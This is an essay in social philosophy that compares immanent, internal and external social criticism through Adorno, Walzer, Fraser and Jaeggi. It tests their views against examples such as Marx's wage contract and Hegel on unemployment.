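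Suppose that a novel about a strike ends with the mill owner's daughter marrying one of the strikers, and that readers find the ending false. A transcendent critic calls the novel petty bourgeois, a label that would fit many other novels and explains nothing about this one. Adorno says that this style of thinking "knows the place of every phenomenon and the essence of none." He also doubts that anyone can stand outside their society. Critics who try tend to appeal to what is natural, but the idea of a natural life is a favourite of the society they reject. He considers wholesale contempt for culture dangerous too, and says that in the Soviet Union it had become a pretext for terror.

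Adorno wants the critic to explain the ending's failure by looking at what the novel was attempting. The novelist may have been timid or wanted the book to sell, but Adorno calls the author's psychology merely the façade of the failure. The novel has to take the conflict between the owner and the workers seriously and also end in reconciliation. Even a braver novelist could make the wedding convincing only by making the conflict smaller than it was. On this account, the ending fails because nobody could meet both demands. Adorno thinks that such contradictions also exist in society, which is divided by conflicting interests but goes on affirming harmony. He therefore prefers a work that lets the contradiction show to one that smooths it over.

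Marx made the employer in his example honest for much the same reason. If a better person in the same position would have produced the same result, the fault does not lie with the person.

The critic still has to rule out the simpler explanation that the novelist wrote a bad ending. If another writer has produced a convincing reconciliation from the same materials, that explanation is right. Adorno offers no test for telling the two cases apart. Even if no novelist could have done better, a flaw in novels is weak evidence about factories. It shows at most that writers of a certain period could not make harmony believable, and there might be several reasons for that.

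Adorno accepts that immanent criticism needs help from outside. A critic who knew only a novel about a strike would not know how real strikes ended, and might think better art was the cure. Even good thinking about a contradiction does not change the conditions behind it. The critic also needs some distance, because only a person "not entirely engulfed" by a culture can follow what happens in it.

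Adorno therefore refuses to choose between the two methods. He borrows Hegel's argument against Kant that anyone who draws a limit has already thought about what lies beyond it. In the same way, a critic who decides to stay inside a culture has already formed some view of it as a whole. Adorno concludes that the critic "must both participate in culture and not participate."

A critic could bring in two things from outside, knowledge and a standard of judgement, and Adorno does not distinguish them. A critic can use any amount of outside knowledge, for example of wages or of how strikes ended, and still judge the society by its own norms, as Marx did when he followed the spinner from the market into the factory. If the critic also has to bring in a standard of judgement, the criticism is at least partly external. Most of Adorno's arguments against pure immanence in this essay show only that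 the critic needs outside knowledge.

### When nobody claims that society is good

Near the end of the essay, he raises a problem that outside knowledge cannot solve. When a nineteenth-century manufacturer said "I pay a fair wage", his critics could ask what "fair" meant and whether the wage was fair. If the manufacturer had said only "that is the wage", they would have had no standard of his own to judge him by.

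Adorno thinks that people in modern society increasingly make no claims for it that a critic could test. Ideology in the older sense consisted of claims that could be false. In its place he sees only "advertisements for the world through its duplication" and a lie that "does not seek belief but commands silence." A film that shows the usual offices and kitchens presents them as what life is like, without arguing that this way of life is just. Immanent critique depended on the gap between what people claimed for their society and what it was. If they claim nothing for it, Adorno says, the society brings the method down with it.

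As a description of 1949 this seems exaggerated. The United Nations had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the year before, and West Germany's new constitution began with the dignity of man. Adorno could answer that nobody believed such words any more, but critics can use a written promise whether or not it was sincere, particularly if they can take it to court. His description fits a regime that rules by terror much better than a parliamentary state. He quotes the spokesman of Hitler's chamber of culture who reached for his gun when he heard the word "culture", and that man did not pretend to any ideal that a critic could have turned against him.

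### Did Adorno get the method from Hegel?

Adorno continued to endorse immanent critique for almost two more decades. In "Why Still Philosophy" (1962), he described dialectics as the attempt to develop philosophical standpoints beyond themselves through immanent critique, and he endorsed the term again in a 1968 lecture on whether modern society was still capitalist. James Gordon Finlayson cites both passages in a 2014 article on the method's origins. According to Finlayson, almost everyone says that Hegel invented immanent criticism, Marx developed it, and the Frankfurt School, above all Adorno, refined it. He calls this the Continuity Thesis and argues against it by separating four claims.

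Hegel may not have originated immanent criticism. He wrote about the nature of philosophical criticism when he was young, but later avoided the word *Kritik* as a name for his own method, and Finlayson thinks he did so on purpose. Walter Benjamin, a friend of Adorno's, credited Friedrich Schlegel with judging a literary work by its own inner structure instead of by general rules, and the philosopher Raymond Geuss traces the idea back to Socrates. If Benjamin is right, Schlegel was one of the founders of immanent criticism, though on de Boer's account Hegel judged Schlegel by a standard that Schlegel had no reason to accept.

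The second claim is that Hegel's dialectical method is the same thing as immanent criticism. Finlayson points out that criticism nearly always finds fault, whereas in Hegel's dialectic each negation also preserves what it negates, and the stages form a system that returns to its beginning. This is a good reason not to equate the two, but Hegel does still use immanent criticism, as in his test of sense-certainty.

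The passages from the 1960s support the usual account on the third claim, that Adorno practised immanent criticism and accepted that name for it. Finlayson remarks that Adorno still endorsed the idea after he had thoroughly analysed the problems it caused for his own theory.

The fourth claim, that Adorno's dialectic is fundamentally Hegelian, is the most disputed. Brian O'Connor (2011), in *Adorno's Reconception of the Dialectic*, argues that Adorno took determinate negation and immanent critique from Hegel, and objected only that Hegel had used them to serve a system. Stone (2014), in *Adorno, Hegel, and Dialectic*, also sees Adorno's account of the Enlightenment as showing allegiance to Hegel's dialectic. Finlayson disagrees. The best evidence for his side is that Adorno dropped the assumption that made Hegel confident of the outcome. In the 1949 essay, Adorno says that dialectical thinkers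 can rely less and less on the identity of subject and object, the idea that thought and reality finally coincide. In a later foreword, *How not to read Hegel*, Finlayson writes that Adorno, Horkheimer and their colleague Herbert Marcuse each took over parts of Hegel selectively. O'Connor could probably agree with that, and their remaining disagreement may be largely about what counts as fundamental.

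The dispute affects what immanent critique can achieve. A critic who doesn't share Hegel's trust in determinate negation can show that a society fails by its own standard and still not know what a better society would be like.

### Knowledge of the bad

Adorno held that nobody can imagine in any detail what a society that had been put right would be like. He therefore needed a basis for criticism that relied neither on a picture of the good society nor on the ideals that the existing one professed. Fabian Freyenhagen argues in *A whole lot of misery* that Adorno found this basis in our knowledge of what is bad for human beings.

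We can know that starvation harms a prisoner without knowing what the best human life would be. Freyenhagen distinguishes the things that are bad for people, the minimal human functioning they reach once they are free of these, and the good life itself. We have learned a great deal from history about what is bad for people, and therefore something about minimal functioning, but on his reading of Adorno we have not yet learned what the good life is. Adorno's best-known moral demand is likewise about preventing something bad. He wrote that Hitler has forced a new categorical imperative on humanity, to arrange our thoughts and actions so that Auschwitz will not repeat itself. People can act on this without agreeing about the ideal society, and a society that obeyed it could still leave its members unable to live well.

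Brian O'Connor, one of three critics Freyenhagen's article replies to, objects that an aversion to pain cannot explain what is wrong with torture. He argues that severe pain is part of many things people choose and find fulfilling, and that torture also humiliates, and we can understand this humiliation only if we already know something of the good it destroys. Freyenhagen replies that physical agony is only one of the bads Adorno recognised, and that we need not explain everything that is wrong with torture to know that we should stop it. This reply seems sufficient for torture, but it would help less with the wage contract, where people disagree about whether the spinner suffers anything bad beyond hard work and low pay.

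Another of the three, Robin Celikates, worries about who decides what is bad. On Freyenhagen's reading, Adorno offers no principle for settling this and relies on the judgement of especially perceptive individuals, who in a bad society are likely to be the lucky and the privileged. Freyenhagen answers that everyone could acquire this judgement in a better society, and grants that more people may be able to acquire it in ours than Adorno thought. His answer still provides no way to settle a disagreement between two perceptive people.

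Freyenhagen also states more exactly the problem of a society that claims nothing for itself. He takes Adorno to be judging a particular period, not refuting immanent critique in general. Capitalism was once justified by appeals to freedom and fairness, but in Adorno's view it later survived without them, so these ideals cannot have been constitutive of it. Celikates objects that some values are too central to how we understand ourselves for us to simply give them up. Freyenhagen accepts that immanent critique works for those values, and concedes that Adorno may have been wrong about the facts.

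He could have conceded more. The norm of freedom does not necessarily disappear from wage labour when employers stop talking about it. An employer who says only "that is the wage" still needs the worker's consent and still may not buy the worker outright. Internal criticism relies on declared ideals, so it becomes impossible when nobody declares any. An immanent critic who finds norms in what people do can continue, provided that norms can exist in a practice without anyone stating them.

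Freyenhagen calls his own version of Adorno's method "internal critique", by which he means that the critic starts from the misery people experience inside a society and uses no standard from beyond it. This is quite different from holding people to norms they accept. The judgement that starvation is bad, however, does not depend on the norms of any particular practice, and in that respect Adorno's basis for criticism looks more like that of external criticism. Evidence of misery can establish that a society harms people, and it gives the critic a reason to care about contradictions. But to show that the society defeats its own norms, the critic still has to find those norms and trace how following them goes wrong.

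Horkheimer had relied on something similar from the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* recounts, he wrote in 1933 that the human striving for happiness is a natural fact that needs no justification, and he understood happiness mainly as freedom from suffering. He therefore never depended wholly on middle-class ideals, and he still had grounds for criticism when they decayed.

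In a recent book, Luiz Philipe de Caux examines how later generations of the Frankfurt School changed what critique is immanent to. The older theorists had looked for their standards mainly in the economy and the culture around it. Jürgen Habermas turned to the norms people rely on whenever they try to reach agreement, and Axel Honneth to the recognition people expect from one another. Such norms persist even when a government stops praising itself, but they may be of little help against the rulers in Adorno's darkest passage, who want silence and don't care whether anyone agrees with them.

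## What can external and internal criticism achieve, and where do they fall short?

An external critic can condemn rulers who don't claim that their society lives up to any ideal, because the critic's standard does not come from them. An internal critic needs a principle the rulers accept, but can then hold them to it without having to prove it first. Fraser poses three challenges to anyone who judges a society by a principle, and we can use them to see the drawbacks of each advantage.

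The critic has to explain why the principle binds anyone, because many principles don't. Fraser borrows an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person needs a reply in the third person. A guest who writes back "I'd love to come" breaks the rule but does nothing wrong. In Fraser's terms, the rule lacks normative authority.

The critic also has to explain how she knows that her own principles are binding. Fraser calls this the challenge of epistemic authority. The challenge is partly political, because what looks like plain justice to the critic may be an illusion that serves her class.

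Finally, the audience has to care about the critic's principle. A principle has practical authority for people if they treat an action's compliance with it as, in itself, some reason to do it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector might call does not treat honesty this way. If a critic's principle lacks practical authority, she could be right about everything and still give her audience no reason to act that it recognises.

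### How external critics answer

Suppose the members of a slave-owning society sincerely believe that some people are natural slaves, and their laws, prayers and schoolbooks all reflect this belief. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral principles hold whatever anyone believes, would say that slavery is wrong there, as it is everywhere. A follower of Rawls would say that it is wrong because nobody who might turn out to be a slave would agree to it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position, talents or interests. For the Rawlsian, principles bind us because people would agree to them under these conditions.

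Both critics have explained why their principles bind the slave-owners, but they find it harder to explain how they know those principles are right. According to Fraser, critics in the immanent tradition find the realist dogmatic, because he has not explained why he can see the true principles of justice and the slave-owner cannot. Against the Rawlsian, they argue, following Hegel, that what people would agree to depends on the situation we imagine them in. If the veil hid their wealth but not their race, for instance, the argument against slavery would fail. So we have to choose the right situation, and the Hegelian doubts that we can do that without already knowing which principles are right.

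A Rawlsian can reply that we need only a little moral knowledge to start. We are sure, for example, that nobody should write the rules to suit themselves. We design the veil of ignorance to fit such judgements, see which principles result, and adjust either the principles or our judgements where they clash. The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, describes a procedure like this as building a model of a morality that people already have, and he thinks Rawls intended nothing more ambitious. But the slave-owners can then ask why a model of somebody else's morality should concern them. Kauppinen says that criticism that relies only on the critic's own norms always invites the reply "so what?", and he tentatively lists the later Rawls as an example.

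The realist's best reply is that some moral knowledge requires no special access. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends the principle that we should not be indifferent to other people's suffering, and finds something crazy in asking what reason we could have to care. Walzer agrees, objecting only that he already knew this. That is a fair objection to calling the principle a discovery, but it helps the realist, because a principle that nearly everybody knows is unlikely to be an illusion of one class. However, the principle doesn't settle very much, since it shows that whipping slaves is wrong but doesn't obviously show that the spinner's wage is.

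External critics say the least about practical authority. Rawls asks only that a theory of justice be able to move reasonable citizens in an ideally just society, so it need not move slave-owners. Walzer imagines travellers from different cultures who meet in outer space, forget their own ways of life, and agree on rules for living together. The rules may suit the place perfectly, as a hotel room suits a traveller, but Walzer sees no reason why the travellers should have to keep living by them at home, where each shares a language and a moral culture with others.

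Walzer's story about hotels and homes works best for people whose homes are tolerable. He grants that exiles and refugees need hotels, though he thinks they want a new home. But a slave already has a home, without any rights in it, and might gladly exchange the household's customs for a plain room that locks from the inside. An external principle can therefore have practical authority for the victims of a practice even when it has none for those who benefit from it.

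### Practices that are consistent and evil

An internal critic compares people's conduct with their own stated aims, and so will find nothing to object to in slave-owners who do what they profess. Stahl points out that people often act unjustly without any inconsistency, and Kauppinen supposes that the Taliban and Nazi Germany acted in line with their stated aims. An external critic can still say that the aims themselves are wrong.

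Walzer accepts that some external criticism is legitimate because he thinks virtually every society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, and a stranger can appeal to this minimal code anywhere. In the Hebrew Bible, the prophet Amos does so when he condemns Israel's neighbours for atrocities against their enemies, such as ripping open pregnant women, but says nothing about their domestic customs. Jonah, sent by God to the foreign city of Nineveh, knows nothing about its laws or gods. He preaches a single sentence, that the city will fall in forty days.

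Walzer considers Jonah a much shallower critic than Amos, yet in the biblical story the people of Nineveh repent after hearing Jonah's warning. Walzer mentions in passing that none of Israel's own prophets could report a similar success. Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that external principles have practical authority, because the people of Nineveh may have changed their ways out of fear of destruction.

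Walzer's chief complaint against external critics is that those who want results, but cannot appeal to anything their audience accepts, will be drawn to "manipulation and compulsion". One of his examples is the Bolsheviks, who brought home from the West a theory with no Russian roots, seized power and ruled Russia as if they had conquered it. Their rivals, the Socialist Revolutionaries, argued from the communal values of the Russian village. Walzer suspects that their story about the village was largely fanciful, but villagers recognised the values in it. In the November 1917 election to the Constituent Assembly, the Socialist Revolutionaries won far more votes than the Bolsheviks, who then dissolved the assembly.

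The Russian case supports Walzer's view of what persuades people, but an external standard can also restrain the powerful. Spanish missionaries condemned Aztec human sacrifice as contrary to natural law, and Walzer thinks their criticism served mainly to justify conquest. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria also condemned the sacrifices, but he argued that Spain had no right to enforce natural law on people who did not acknowledge it. He made an exception for protecting the innocent because, he argued, most of the victims were killed against their will.

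### Did Wollstonecraft only want better wives?

Fraser compares the two campaigners for women's education, calling Wollstonecraft's criticism reparative and de Gouges's transformative. Her comparison raises the opposite worry, that critics who keep to a society's own standards can only repair it.

Wollstonecraft's book fits this contrast only in part. She does make the domestic argument, promising men that free women will be more faithful wives and more reasonable mothers. But she wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) in response to the French statesman Talleyrand, who wanted girls to share boys' schooling only until the age of eight. In her dedication to him, she asks whether men fighting for their own freedom can consistently subjugate women. She also argues that women have the same capacity for reason as men. She grants that many women live for pleasure, but she blames the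 education society gives them and denies that their behaviour proves "a sex in souls".

Wollstonecraft therefore resembles de Gouges more than Fraser's contrast suggests. Both could insist that women had the rights the revolutionaries had declared for "man". Walzer thinks moral progress consists less in finding new principles than in extending old ones to people they used to exclude. If he is right, critics can start from accepted norms and still demand enormous changes. To treat women as the equals of men, France would have needed different schools, marriages and parliaments.

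Fraser could answer that including women created a new norm, even though the words stayed the same. She would be right if a principle means only what the people who first stated it had in mind, but not if it also covers what their reasons for it imply. Anyone who criticises a society by its own principles has to take a view on how much those principles cover.

### The connected critic

Walzer thinks the critic's job is to interpret. He says realists claim to discover moral principles and Rawlsians claim to invent them, but he thinks neither is necessary, because people already have a morality and spend much of their lives arguing about what it requires. He compares the external critic to an imperial judge in a colony, who applies principles from the capital to people whose common life he does not share. The connected critic is more like a local judge, who argues with neighbours about principles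 they hold in common. Connected critics still need some distance from the powerful, but Walzer measures it "in inches".

Amos was this kind of critic at home in Israel in the eighth century BC. Israelite law required a lender who took a poor neighbour's cloak as security to return it by sunset, because the neighbour had nothing else to sleep in. Amos describes rich people lying beside the altars on such cloaks. He does not need to quote the law, since his listeners know it. He also describes merchants who keep the Sabbath but are impatient for it to end so they can resume cheating their customers.

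This criticism can claim practical authority because the merchants honour the law they are breaking. But the tradition also demanded sacrifices and festivals, which the merchants provided, so Amos had to show that justice mattered more. Walzer admits that no argument could settle this for good. He thinks Amos gave the more convincing reading, and he takes the priest Amaziah's failure to defend the rituals against Amos as a sign of this. This is weak evidence, since we know of the quarrel only from the Book of Amos.

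Walzer says that our existing morality binds us because we became moral beings through it. This explains why people start from the morality they have, but by the same reasoning the slave-owners' morality would bind them, since it formed them too. Kauppinen observes that norms do not bind us just because we accept them. He is discussing critics who apply their own society's norms to others, but the point applies equally to the norms an internal critic finds in the audience.

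### Can a critic do without a theory of society?

In Marx's example, the spinner's wage looks like exploitation only under the labor theory of value, which most economists reject. In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, a later reply to Honneth, Walzer argues that critics do not need such theories. The prophet Isaiah condemned the rich for grinding the faces of the poor, which Walzer says is wrong "whether or not the labor theory of value is right". He suspects that exploitation is wrong in the same way.

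Honneth objects that Isaiah condemned particular acts by the rich and powerful, whereas Marx explained how many people's decisions could result in exploitation that no one intended. Walzer answers that theory can also mislead. He quotes an essay in which Horkheimer saw a loss of freedom in modern pedestrians waiting for traffic lights, when in 1900 people had crossed the street as they chose. Walzer points out that pedestrians often chat while they wait, perhaps even about politics, and he doubts that their obedience to the lights matters.

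Walzer is probably right that we can recognise a wrong without a theory. But a critic needs the kind of explanation Honneth has in mind to understand why the wrong continues after the worst offenders have apologised. Shaming employers may be enough if they take bribes, but in the merit society the wrong could continue even if every employer were honest.

### Stated and unstated norms

Kauppinen's simple internal critique, which holds people to norms they openly avow, takes two forms. The critic exposes the people in charge if they know they are betraying their stated aims, and otherwise tries to show them the results of what they do, in the hope that they will change.

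Many people who violate their own norms are somewhere between hypocrisy and honest error. Heidegren's *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique* mentions a well-known example, *An American Dilemma* (1944), in which the Swedish social scientist Gunnar Myrdal criticised white Americans for betraying their own creed. They escaped outright hypocrisy only by telling themselves that black people were different by nature. A critic cannot simply expose such people as hypocrites, because they half believe their excuse, and new information may not change their minds, because the excuse is so convenient.

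Reconstructive criticism, which relies on unstated norms, also has two forms. In the weak form, the critic uses norms that a particular society happens to have. In the strong form, the critic uses norms that every human society must have, and Kauppinen thinks respect for persons is one of these. The strong form could reach a fanatic whose conduct matches his creed, such as the Taliban recruit who feels vaguely guilty.

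In a discussion of Honneth's work, Kauppinen raises two difficulties for this approach. The critic has to explain why the unstated norm should outweigh the stated ones, since the recruit could decide that his guilt was a weakness to overcome, and why a group should, by its own standards, extend equal respect to all its members, let alone to outsiders. The strong form also needs an argument about human beings in general to show that every society must contain a norm of respect, and this argument may be no easier to provide than the moral realist's.

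### Lowering the ideal

The demand for consistency, which Stahl thinks too weak, lets people change their ideal instead of their conduct. Marx mocked English defenders of the seven-day working week for holding such views "in a country of Sabbatarians". The mill owners could have become consistent by closing on Sundays or by ceasing to believe in the Sabbath. Kauppinen similarly notes that people can easily change the norms they state. The slave-owners' ideal was low enough for them to meet from the start, and a society that once professed a higher ideal can end up in the same position by lowering it.

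Sometimes a group's conduct is better than its ideals, a possibility Stahl mentions without giving an example. Suppose the people of a village profess contempt for a neighbouring sect, but trade with its members and nurse them when they are ill. A critic who asked only for consistency would have no reason to want them to give up the contempt rather than the nursing.

Walzer partly answers this with an idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. A ruling class cannot simply announce ideals that suit it, because it has to win over people who have ideas of their own. When the French middle classes demanded equality, they mainly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent, but they also let the poor take the word more broadly, to mean that no citizen is better than another. Rulers who won consent with such a promise may lose that consent if they withdraw the promise. This gives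 them a strong motive not to lower the ideal, but an internal critic who wants to say that lowering it would be wrong needs another argument.

Stahl considers Walzer more than an internal critic, because Walzer's critic can find meanings in a norm that people have not yet acknowledged. But he thinks Walzer leaves no room for critics who want to transform a society radically. He argues that Walzer assumes a single moral framework that everyone accepts, which few modern practices have, and that Walzer tends to equate this framework with the dominant view of it.

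The complaint about a single framework is only partly fair. Walzer describes the religion of Amos's day as contentious and plural, and says the prophets helped create the coherence that later readers found in it. He also denies that the best interpretation is the one most people already hold. But these replies make it harder to explain how a critic knows which interpretation is right. If a tradition contains both justice and sacrifice, and the critic may contradict the majority, she cannot tell from shared values alone which to put first.

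### Does Jaeggi's alternative lack a politics?

Jaeggi objects that internal criticism asks people to change their conduct but leaves the norm as it was. In *The Political Deficit of Immanent Critique*, Marco Solinas (2021) argues that her objections to Walzer are inconsistent in many respects. He sees them as a symptom of a larger "political deficit" in the method she takes from Hegel, and he finds the same deficit in her use of Marx's critique of ideology. He proposes to remedy it with Walzer's reading of Gramsci, who held that groups struggle over the leading ideas of their society.

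The history of the word "equality" supports part of this reply. The critics who turned it against capitalism changed the norm by making a secondary meaning central, which produced a standard that the middle-class revolutionaries would have rejected. In Gramsci's account, the people whom the narrower meaning left poor also have a reason to fight for the larger one. A critic who shows only that a norm defeats itself has not yet said who will change it, or how they could prevail against those who benefit from it.

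In *Critica sociale organica* (2023), Solinas finds shortcomings in both Walzer and Jaeggi and outlines an "organic" form of criticism, again inspired by Gramsci, that would avoid paternalism without giving up the aim of emancipation. Gramsci's ideas can help explain how one meaning of equality displaces another, but they do not explain why a worker is wrong to believe that equality before the law is enough. Walzer doubts that anyone could prove this to him.

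## How does Jaeggi show that a form of life contradicts itself?

Jaeggi treats a form of life as a shared attempt to solve a problem and judges it by what the people living in it would count as a solution. She then argues that the attempt fails by this standard and causes its own failure. Walzer left critics with rival interpretations of shared values and no way to prove one right. Jaeggi hopes that this kind of failure gives critics firmer grounds for criticism.

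### Forms of life and their problems

In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014, in English 2018), Jaeggi describes a form of life as a connected bundle of practices, such as the family or a society organised around paid work. Susen explains that Jaeggi distinguishes it from a lifestyle, which one person can take up and drop within a year. A form of life lasts longer, shapes people more deeply and is always shared. It is also less formally codified than an institution. Marriage has a legal code, but most of what people expect of a family is unwritten.

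People develop these bundles of practices in response to problems. In *Précis*, a summary of her later book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) gives a simple example. Clean drinking water was scarce in medieval Europe, so people brewed beer, while Koreans with the same problem made soup. Most of the problems that interest her are less simple, because people already have expectations when they meet them. Parents have to keep their children alive, but they usually also believe that a child needs affection. If they fed their children well but never spoke to them, they would fail by their own idea of what a family is for.

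Jaeggi distinguishes three ways to justify a norm. For example, someone could defend the rule that a teacher who marks an essay should explain the mistakes by saying that the staff agreed on it, that pupils don't learn otherwise, or that a good education helps pupils to think for themselves. Jaeggi rejects the appeal to convention and argues that the other two justifications belong together. If a school drills its pupils in model answers and they all pass the examination, we can't say whether its teaching works until we know what education is for. She calls norms justified in both ways ethical-functional, because they specify both how to keep a practice going and what it means to do it well.

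A critic who says a school does not work is judging it by a standard of good schooling. If Jaeggi is right, the teachers cannot dismiss that standard as the critic's private taste, because they rely on a similar one whenever they decide how to teach.

### Norms that are effective and still defeat themselves

Jaeggi thinks internal criticism cannot reach the deeper faults of a form of life. Krüger reports in *Symposium zu Rahel Jaeggi* that she also finds it prone to relativism and doubts that anyone in a pluralist society can clearly separate inside from outside. Her own method differs first in the norms it selects. The critic has to start from constitutive norms, such as the rule that an employer needs the worker's consent.

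The norms must also be effective, unlike an ideal that people praise but ignore. Jaeggi (2008), in *Repensando a ideologia*, the Portuguese translation of her essay "Rethinking Ideology", uses Marx's wage contract as her example because freedom and equality govern the contract and so help bring about their own reversal. She uses it to show the form of the argument, without claiming that Marx's economics is correct.

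Jaeggi's more recent example comes from the early 2000s, when German governments cut social security in the name of independence and initiative, and offered unemployed people a grant to set themselves up as an "Ich-AG", roughly "Me, Inc." She observes that even people who could expect nothing good from the cuts shared these ideals. Proving that the ministers were cynics would not have weakened those people's belief in them.

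The failure must also be systematic, so that it recurs even when everyone behaves decently. Finally, in a phrase Susen quotes, the critic has to measure "not only reality against the norm, therefore, but also the norm against reality."

### Hegel on poverty

Jaeggi's main example is a society that promises its members a place through work but also produces people without work. She takes it from the *Philosophy of Right*, where Hegel describes civil society, the sphere in which people pursue their own interests through work and trade. According to Honneth, in *Labour*, Hegel holds that a man (he had only men in mind) "is somebody" in this society through his competence and regular income, and finds his honour in a recognised occupation. A job therefore gives him standing as well as a living. Hegel adds that civil society loosens the ties of family and land that once supported people, so it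 owes them another way to support themselves.

Hegel explains how this goes wrong in paragraphs 241 to 246. When trade flourishes, population and industry grow and fortunes increase. But work also becomes more divided and more limited, and the people who do it become dependent and poor. If many of them sink below the standard of living that a member of that society needs, they lose their sense of right and the honour of living by their own labour. He calls them a "rabble", a term that describes their attitude as much as their income. Their existence makes it easier for a few people to amass great wealth.

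Hegel then considers two remedies. The rich, or public foundations, could support the poor directly, but this would feed them without their working, which violates the principle of civil society and its members' sense of independence. The authorities could instead provide work, but that would increase the quantity of goods, and Hegel thinks the trouble began with too many goods and too few customers who could pay for them. He concludes that civil society, despite its wealth, is not rich enough to prevent poverty, and that it is driven to look abroad for customers.

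In Fraser's restatement of the example, members of this society believe that a social order is legitimate only if it gives everyone a place, and that the proper way to get a place is to take part in the labour market. If a society organised this way tends to produce high unemployment, it is illegitimate by its own standard. Fraser calls a norm "structurally self-undermining" when adopting it leads to violations of it.

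The society contradicts itself, rather than merely breaking a promise, because both remedies for unemployment fail. An internal critic who saw the unemployed would tell the authorities to feed them or hire them. Hegel argues that feeding them breaks the norm, and that hiring them worsens the cause of the problem. If either remedy worked, the society could keep its promise without changing it.

### Is the unemployment built in?

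High unemployment does not by itself show that the labour market contradicts itself, since bad policy could also cause it. The critic needs a cause that operates when people follow the market's norms, and Hegel's cause is doubtful. Making goods also generates wages and profits, which people spend on other goods, and workers who lose jobs in one trade often find them in another. Output per worker has risen many times over since 1821, yet most people in rich countries who want a job have one. Demand can still collapse in a slump, but governments can then spend more or lower interest rates, so a slump they could have ended this way is a failure of policy.

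The economist Michał Kalecki suggested a more promising cause in 1943. He thought governments could achieve full employment by spending, but that employers would resist attempts to make it permanent, because workers who could easily find another job would no longer fear dismissal. If he was right, employers need some people to be out of work to keep the rest disciplined. Unemployment would then follow from the authority that wage labour gives employers, and governments would tolerate it even when they knew how to end it.

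This claim can be tested against evidence. If it is right, long periods of full employment should strengthen workers and lead employers to press for an end to full employment. The history of the 1970s roughly fits, since unions in several countries were strong after two decades of full employment and governments then accepted higher unemployment to bring down inflation. But oil prices had also risen steeply, so it is hard to say how much of the change Kalecki's mechanism explains.

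Countries that kept unemployment low for decades are the best evidence against a built-in failure. In West Germany it was below 1 per cent for much of the 1960s. A defender of Jaeggi could reply that many married women there had no paid job and did not count as unemployed, so work gave only some people a place in society. This reply does not apply to Sweden, where most women had paid work by about 1990 and unemployment had mostly stayed at 2 or 3 per cent since the 1950s.

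Fraser says only that such a society is *disposed* to produce unemployment, and a disposition can exist without taking effect, as a vase is fragile even if it never breaks. Sweden's retraining schemes and wage bargaining may therefore have held back a tendency that was there all along. But if they did, the society can keep its promise through such measures, as an internal critic would say. A critic who wants to show a contradiction would have to argue that the measures eventually fail, or that they conflict with the labour market's own norms. The evidence supports a tendency in lightly regulated labour markets much better than it supports a contradiction in every society built around paid work.

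### Does work promise membership?

The example also depends on the claim that membership is part of what paid work is for. Testa, in *How are Bundles of Social Practices Constituted?*, accuses Jaeggi of "normative essentialism", the belief that each practice has a guiding purpose and a set of norms that make it what it is. He reconstructs her reasoning as an argument that we can criticise only things to which norms apply, and we do criticise practices, so norms must structure practices. Testa replies that this would show at most how we have to think of practices when we criticise them. Similarly, a detective has to treat a disappearance as a possible crime to investigate it, but treating it that way does not make it a crime.

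He adds that many practices have no single purpose. Economists disagree about whether money is mainly a means of exchange, a unit of account or a store of value, yet people use it without difficulty. Because Jaeggi identifies a practice by its purpose, she has to say that a customer who flirts with the shopkeeper is taking part in two practices. Testa finds that this produces an implausible number of practices.

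Paid work, like money, has several purposes. It provides people with incomes, supplies goods and gives many people a position in society. If belonging is only one of these purposes, a society with many unemployed people has failed in one way and may have succeeded in others. A critic who calls belonging *the* promise of work has selected one purpose from several, as de Boer said Hegel did.

Jaeggi has a partial reply. Testa notes that, in her view, nobody can determine in advance which practices are essential to a form of life. The purpose of work then has to be investigated, for example by looking at what happens to people who have none. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief generally lost the right to vote, which suggests that Hegel did not invent the connection between work and membership. But a gentleman who lived on his rents kept his vote, so the norm may have required people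 to support themselves rather than to work.

A country can also stop tying political rights to self-support and keep wage labour, as Britain did. The norm of membership through work is therefore constitutive of one particular form of life, the work-centred society, and not of wage labour in general. This is enough for Jaeggi's example, but it limits what it could prove about capitalism.

### Learning and blocked learning

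If the contradiction is real, people could remove it by giving everyone a place regardless of employment, by sharing out the available work, or by ceasing to care about those without work. As in the spinner's case, we can't tell from the contradiction alone which to choose. Jaeggi acknowledges this difficulty in "Rethinking Ideology" and answers it with Hegel's determinate negation.

*Progress and Regression* develops this into a way of comparing changes. Jaeggi defines progress as a process in which people solve problems and accumulate experience, and regression as one in which something systematically blocks that learning. In her example, a farming society has a first-order problem when months without rain cause a famine. If droughts are frequent and the society still builds no grain stores, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it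 from dealing with the first. Her modern example is Utah's governor calling on people to pray in 2022, when the Colorado River was drying up.

Progress and regression concern these second-order problems. Jaeggi asks whether a society has "learned to learn", not merely whether it has dealt with a particular shortage. In her view, therefore, a society does not necessarily make progress when it gets a failing practice to work again.

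The fall in unemployment under the Nazis shows why she needs this restriction. Germany had about six million unemployed people at the beginning of 1933 and fewer than half a million in 1938, partly because of public works and rearmament. The government also offered loans to couples if the bride gave up her job. If reducing unemployment were enough, this would count as progress. Jaeggi calls Europe's turn to fascism a regression, and her theory can explain why. The regime banned free trade unions and opposition newspapers, through which people could have reported how its policies affected them.

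That explanation is correct as far as it goes, but it seems backwards. Most people condemn the regime for what it did to its victims, and would do so even if it had been excellent at learning from experience. *Trust the Process* (2025) makes this objection in general form, arguing that Jaeggi has not justified her purely procedural approach and that there is nothing wrong with simply identifying particular changes as moral progress.

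One of Jaeggi's own examples adds to the difficulty. She says that if she woke up able to fly, it would be strange to call this progress in flying, since she would have learned nothing. By the same reasoning, if a foreign army freed all the slaves in a country overnight, the country would have changed for the better without making progress. This seems a sensible use of the word, but Jaeggi also claims that we understand what is good by understanding progress, and not the reverse. If we can see that the slaves' freedom is good before anybody has learned anything, we already know something about the good that does not come from her theory.

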